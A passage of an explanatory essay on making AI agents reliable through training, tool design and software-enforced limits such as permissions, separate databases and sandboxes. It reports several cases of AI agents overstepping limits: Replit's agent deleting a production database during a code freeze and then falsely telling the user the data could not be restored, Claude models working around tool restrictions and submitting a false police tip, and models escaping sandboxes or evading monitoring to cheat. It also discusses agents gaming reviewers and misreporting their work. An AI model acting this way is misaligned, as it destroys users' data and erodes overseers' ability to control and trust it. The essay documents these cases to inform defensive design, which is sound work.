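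These results support training inside scaffolds, but not fitting a model closely to one of them. They also reduce the risk for developers who often change their scaffold. Some dependence on the scaffold remains. The models in *Harness-S* (2026) still outperformed other models in unfamiliar scaffolds, but scored lower there than in their own.

### Expensive runs and scarce tasks

Producing whole runs takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues compared four runs per question, and their finished system used about 337,000 tokens per question. At that rate, each comparison takes about 1.3 million tokens. Moonshot reduced the compute needed by starting the orchestrator's training with smaller sub-agents. Changing a prompt takes much less compute, so training makes most sense when many users will benefit.

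Long tasks with reliable scores are also scarce. The Wisconsin team started with 13,579 existing web questions, of which 3,099 were in English. After checking answers and repairing broken paths, they could use 1,329. A model generated another 350 questions, but people had to check each one and record the answer.

Models also learn the least from the hardest tasks. If an agent succeeds in 1% of its runs, a group of eight runs has a 92% chance of containing no successes, in which case the final scores give GRPO no training signal. Partial credit provides a signal, but it can also encourage incomplete answers, as the Wisconsin study found.

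### Learning to satisfy the reviewer

An agent trained with a reviewer whose approval counts towards its score may learn to win approval without improving the work. Moonshot uses model graders for qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness and a document's appearance. To make the graders harder to exploit, it gives them several sets of criteria suited to different tasks. This should stop an agent from exploiting a quirk in one set, but not a weakness that all the graders share.

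Wu and colleagues avoided much of the problem by basing the team's reward on known correct answers, which the agents never saw. An agent that fooled its reviewer but gave a wrong answer still received no reward. A literature survey has no answer key, so a reviewer might have to grade it. Training would then reinforce excuses like those Greenblatt's agents gave their reviewers, whenever they persuaded the reviewer.

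Training the reviewer at the same time doesn't solve this by itself. If the reviewer earns points when the agent's work passes, both can score well by lowering the standard. If it earns points for finding faults, it may learn to invent them. Experts could grade a sample of the surveys to show whether the agent or the reviewer was right, but if each survey takes hours to check, they can't produce the thousands of scores that this kind of training often uses.

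## Limits enforced by ordinary software

Better training can make harmful actions rarer, but some are too serious to allow even rarely. Some engineers argue that developers should use ordinary software outside the model to make such actions impossible, or at least reversible, instead of relying on an instruction or a trained habit to prevent them. Anthropic takes this view of its own products, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). The company sets fixed limits on an agent's files, network connections and running programs, so that safety doesn't depend solely on permission requests or safeguards in the model.

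### Asking, checking and enforcing

Suppose the online shop lets an agent rewrite the website's code but doesn't want it to touch the production database, which holds customers' real orders. The shop can ask the agent to leave the database alone, check what the agent does, or use ordinary software to block its access.

Asking means writing the rule into the prompt. Training the model to be careful with databases is similar, because the model's output still determines which commands run. Checking means that a person or another model looks at each command before it runs and can stop it. Enforcing means giving the agent an account without permission to change the database, so that the database rejects any command that would change it.

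Suppose the agent does 100 jobs a day and, despite the rule, tries to delete orders in one job out of 1,000. If the shop relies on the rule alone, it loses orders about every ten days. If it adds a checker that stops 95% of these attempts, it loses orders about every 200 days. If the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete orders, the agent can't delete them through that account.

Enforcement by software is also easier to test than an agent's obedience. A developer may need thousands of runs without a violation to show that an agent rarely breaks a rule. A permission works the same way every time, so the developer can test it by logging in with the agent's account and trying to delete a test record.

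But a permission that someone sets wrongly also fails every time. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude models got into real computer systems after a configuration mistake left their security exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on that configuration as its only defence. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state the limits in the prompt, and monitor the run so that they can stop it.

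Anthropic also changed how it words such limits. The models in the July incidents had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. Anthropic now recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim about the environment. If the shop told its agent "you have no access to the production database" and was wrong, the agent might mistake the real database for a test copy.

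### The deletion at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but a rollback worked when he tried it.

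Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Masad also mentioned the company's backups and promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Separate databases protect the data regardless of why the agent ignored the freeze, so a developer can prevent a repeat without knowing the cause. But they wouldn't have stopped the agent from giving Lemkin false information about the rollback.

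### Permissions, copies and backups

The shop could protect its database in several ways, each of which limits a different part of the agent's work:

- **Narrow permissions** limit what the agent's account can do. It might be able to edit the website's code and read the product catalogue, but not open the order records.
- **Separate test and live systems** let the agent work on a copy of the database. If it deletes the copy, the shop makes another one.
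- **Typed tool inputs** replace free-form commands with a fixed form. A command line accepts almost anything, including an order to delete every record. A tool that accepts only an order number and a valid delivery date can still set the wrong date, but it can't delete anything.
- **Fixed control flow** means that a program decides the order of the steps. It makes a backup, lets the agent change the copy, runs the tests, and updates the live system only if they pass. The agent can't skip the backup.

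The shop could also require a person to confirm each risky step, but people get used to clicking "yes". Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the 93% doesn't show that users approved anything harmful. Still, the drop in attention is a reason to save confirmation for steps that nobody can undo, since people are more likely to read requests when they see only a few.

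When prevention fails, rollback can restore an earlier state. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. Restoring last night's copy of a store's database loses today's orders, and rollback can't unsend an email. Developers can also roll back a model's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking, then changed the training tasks before resuming.

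### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data meant for paying or authorised users, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

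Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Anthropic had already asked outside testers to confirm that their security exercises were solvable, because agents often look for another way to complete an impossible one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention ordinary forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in a police tip form with an invented sighting and sent it. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.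 Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

The tip was dated 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. It's usually safer to list what an agent may do than what it may not. A longer list of bans might have prevented this tip, but it would have left other gaps. A tool that could open pages but not send anything would have prevented the tip even if nobody had thought of police forms.

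Wording doesn't explain every case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first.

Anthropic responded mainly by limiting what its agents could reach. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving its internal agents to more tightly contained infrastructure. It is also changing its training, but says alignment training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term. Anthropic cut internet access first even though it can retrain Claude, which most developers who use Claude can't do.

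Anthropic also built new software to block such actions. In tests, the software stopped all the cases Anthropic had described, but that is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic didn't publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed, or how often the behaviour occurred.

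### Tools that prevent mistakes

A better environment can help an agent finish its work as well as make it safer. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) changed how the tools behaved but kept the same models and prompts. They studied 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The tasks involved a simulated airline and shop, a file system, and customer and medical records. They marked the first unsuccessful step in each run and sorted the failures into six types.

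The table adds up GPT-4.1's failures on the 150 tasks that the team used to design its changes:

| First failure | Change to the tools | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't find the necessary information | Show what is nearby or how many records remain | 13 | 2 |
| Lost track of where it was | Confirm the new location after each move | 3 | 1 |
| Misused information from a tool | Return sorted lists and finished calculations | 14 | 6 |
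| Broke or misapplied a rule | Check the rule, and label what it allows | 4 | 4 |
| Didn't follow the user's instruction | None | 7 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns or text | Carry out the likely next step in advance | 12 | 8 |
| Total | | 53 | 32 |

In the medical tasks, the tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents often treated it as complete. A simple change, having the tool also report how many records remained, reduced these failures from ten to none. But the agents then read so much that four runs hit their limits on turns or text.

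The airline's tools checked each booking change against the rules and rejected invalid ones. These checks can't help an agent that wrongly treats a permitted change as forbidden, because it never attempts the change. So the tools also labelled each booking as changeable or not. Rule failures did not become less common overall, though four cases are too few to judge by. Most of the improvement came from giving the agents information and doing calculations for them, not from blocking actions.

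Song and colleagues found that a model could do many of the calculations it had got wrong during a task. When they gave it only the numbers it needed, it consistently got those calculations right. They blame the other material in the context window for the mistakes, which suggests that moving a calculation into a tool can fix a failure that looks like poor arithmetic.

Across the three models, success rose by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 points, depending on the type of work. The gain averaged 11.8 points on the tasks used to design the changes and 7.0 points on new ones. A small model trained specifically for agent work gained 8.8 points on the new tasks, so better tools can add to the benefits of training. However, these models are old, and a newer one might notice an incomplete medical history without help.

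### Letting a program run the investigation

Jha, Arora and colleagues went further in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) and took most of the planning away from the model. Their system, EoG, finds the cause of failures in large computer services. An ordinary agent decides what to examine next, and the order can change its conclusion. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tested as an ordinary agent, found the right cause at least once in 89% of cases but in every run in only 51%.

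EoG divides the work between the model and a fixed program, called the controller:

1. The controller starts with the services that raised an alarm and uses a map of which services depend on each other.
2. It picks a service, collects a limited amount of evidence about it, and passes this to the model with the findings about its neighbours.
3. The model labels the service as an origin of the problem, a symptom, healthy or undecided. It can also suggest other services to examine.
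4. If a label changes, the controller has the model look at the neighbours again. If the model keeps changing its mind about a service, the controller marks it undecided.
5. The controller stops when nothing is left to examine or the budget runs out. It then picks out the origins that have no other origin behind them.

For example, a sale may send a flood of customers to a website, and each service may pass on more requests than it receives, until the database runs out of memory. The database then looks like the cause of the failure, but restarting it wouldn't solve the problem. The controller goes back to a service when its neighbours' labels change, so the model can correct an early mistake without starting again.

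The controller, rather than the model, keeps track of the investigation and determines when it is finished. This design also makes the system safer because the model can only request data and can't run its own code.

Jha and colleagues report that EoG's F1 score for results that hold in most runs was on average seven times that of ordinary agents. F1 combines the share of true causes a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct. It can't exceed 1, so some of the ordinary agents must have scored below about 0.15, and the large multiple partly reflects how badly they did. EoG also needs a map of how things depend on each other, which a company may have for its servers but a researcher rarely has for an open question.

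### Salesforce's long prompt

In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Sharma and Hegde describe a similar change to a system they worked on at the software company Salesforce. The company runs its services in packages called containers, and 86% of these containers used less than 20% of the processor capacity they had requested. Sharma and Hegde wanted an agent to find the settings that controlled these requests and lower them. But the same setting could appear in several places with different values, and even experienced engineers often had to investigate which value took effect.

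The agent's developers first added instructions for each new exception, until the prompt resembled "software written in English". This made the prompt harder to maintain without making the agent much more reliable. They then divided the work among several agents, upgraded the models and added reviewers, but the same input could still produce different plans.

They report success after limiting the model to the parts of the task that required interpretation. One agent now works out which settings control a service and passes them in a fixed format to a solver, which searches systematically for the best combination of values. Another agent then writes the changes, and automatic builds and tests check them.

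Sharma and Hegde say that reliability improved dramatically, but they give no figures, and they are describing their own company's product. They also changed several things, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The solver always gives the same answer to the same input, but if the first agent picks the wrong setting, it will give the same wrong answer every time. The tests may catch the mistake only if it breaks something.

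### What a permission can't cover

A program can block an action only if a developer can describe it precisely enough. A developer can easily turn "don't delete orders" into a permission, but not "don't make the website confusing." A rule could require every new design to load within two seconds, but the design might still be ugly or useless. In Song and colleagues' study, agents ignored what a user had asked for even though they had the right tools, and the team had no change to the environment that directly addressed this.

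Useful agents also need ways to act on the outside world, and these can be misused. InfoQ reports that Anthropic had to revise its own containment after failures along network routes it had deliberately allowed. The barrier itself can also have flaws. In one OpenAI evaluation, models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability.

A model's habits still matter when software limits what it can do. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Better-trained agents test the barriers less often, which matters most when a barrier has a flaw its developers haven't found.

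Every restriction also prevents some useful work. If the shop's agent can't change the live database, it can't repair a corrupted order overnight, and a person has to do it. An agent without internet access can't check whether a software package has a new version. The shop might accept these limits for its order records but not for its product descriptions, where a mistake is easy to see and reverse.

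Permissions can't ensure that an agent's report is true. The shop can require the agent to try every change on a test copy and block its access to the real orders, but the agent can still write that it read the old code carefully and found no other bugs when it only skimmed a few files.
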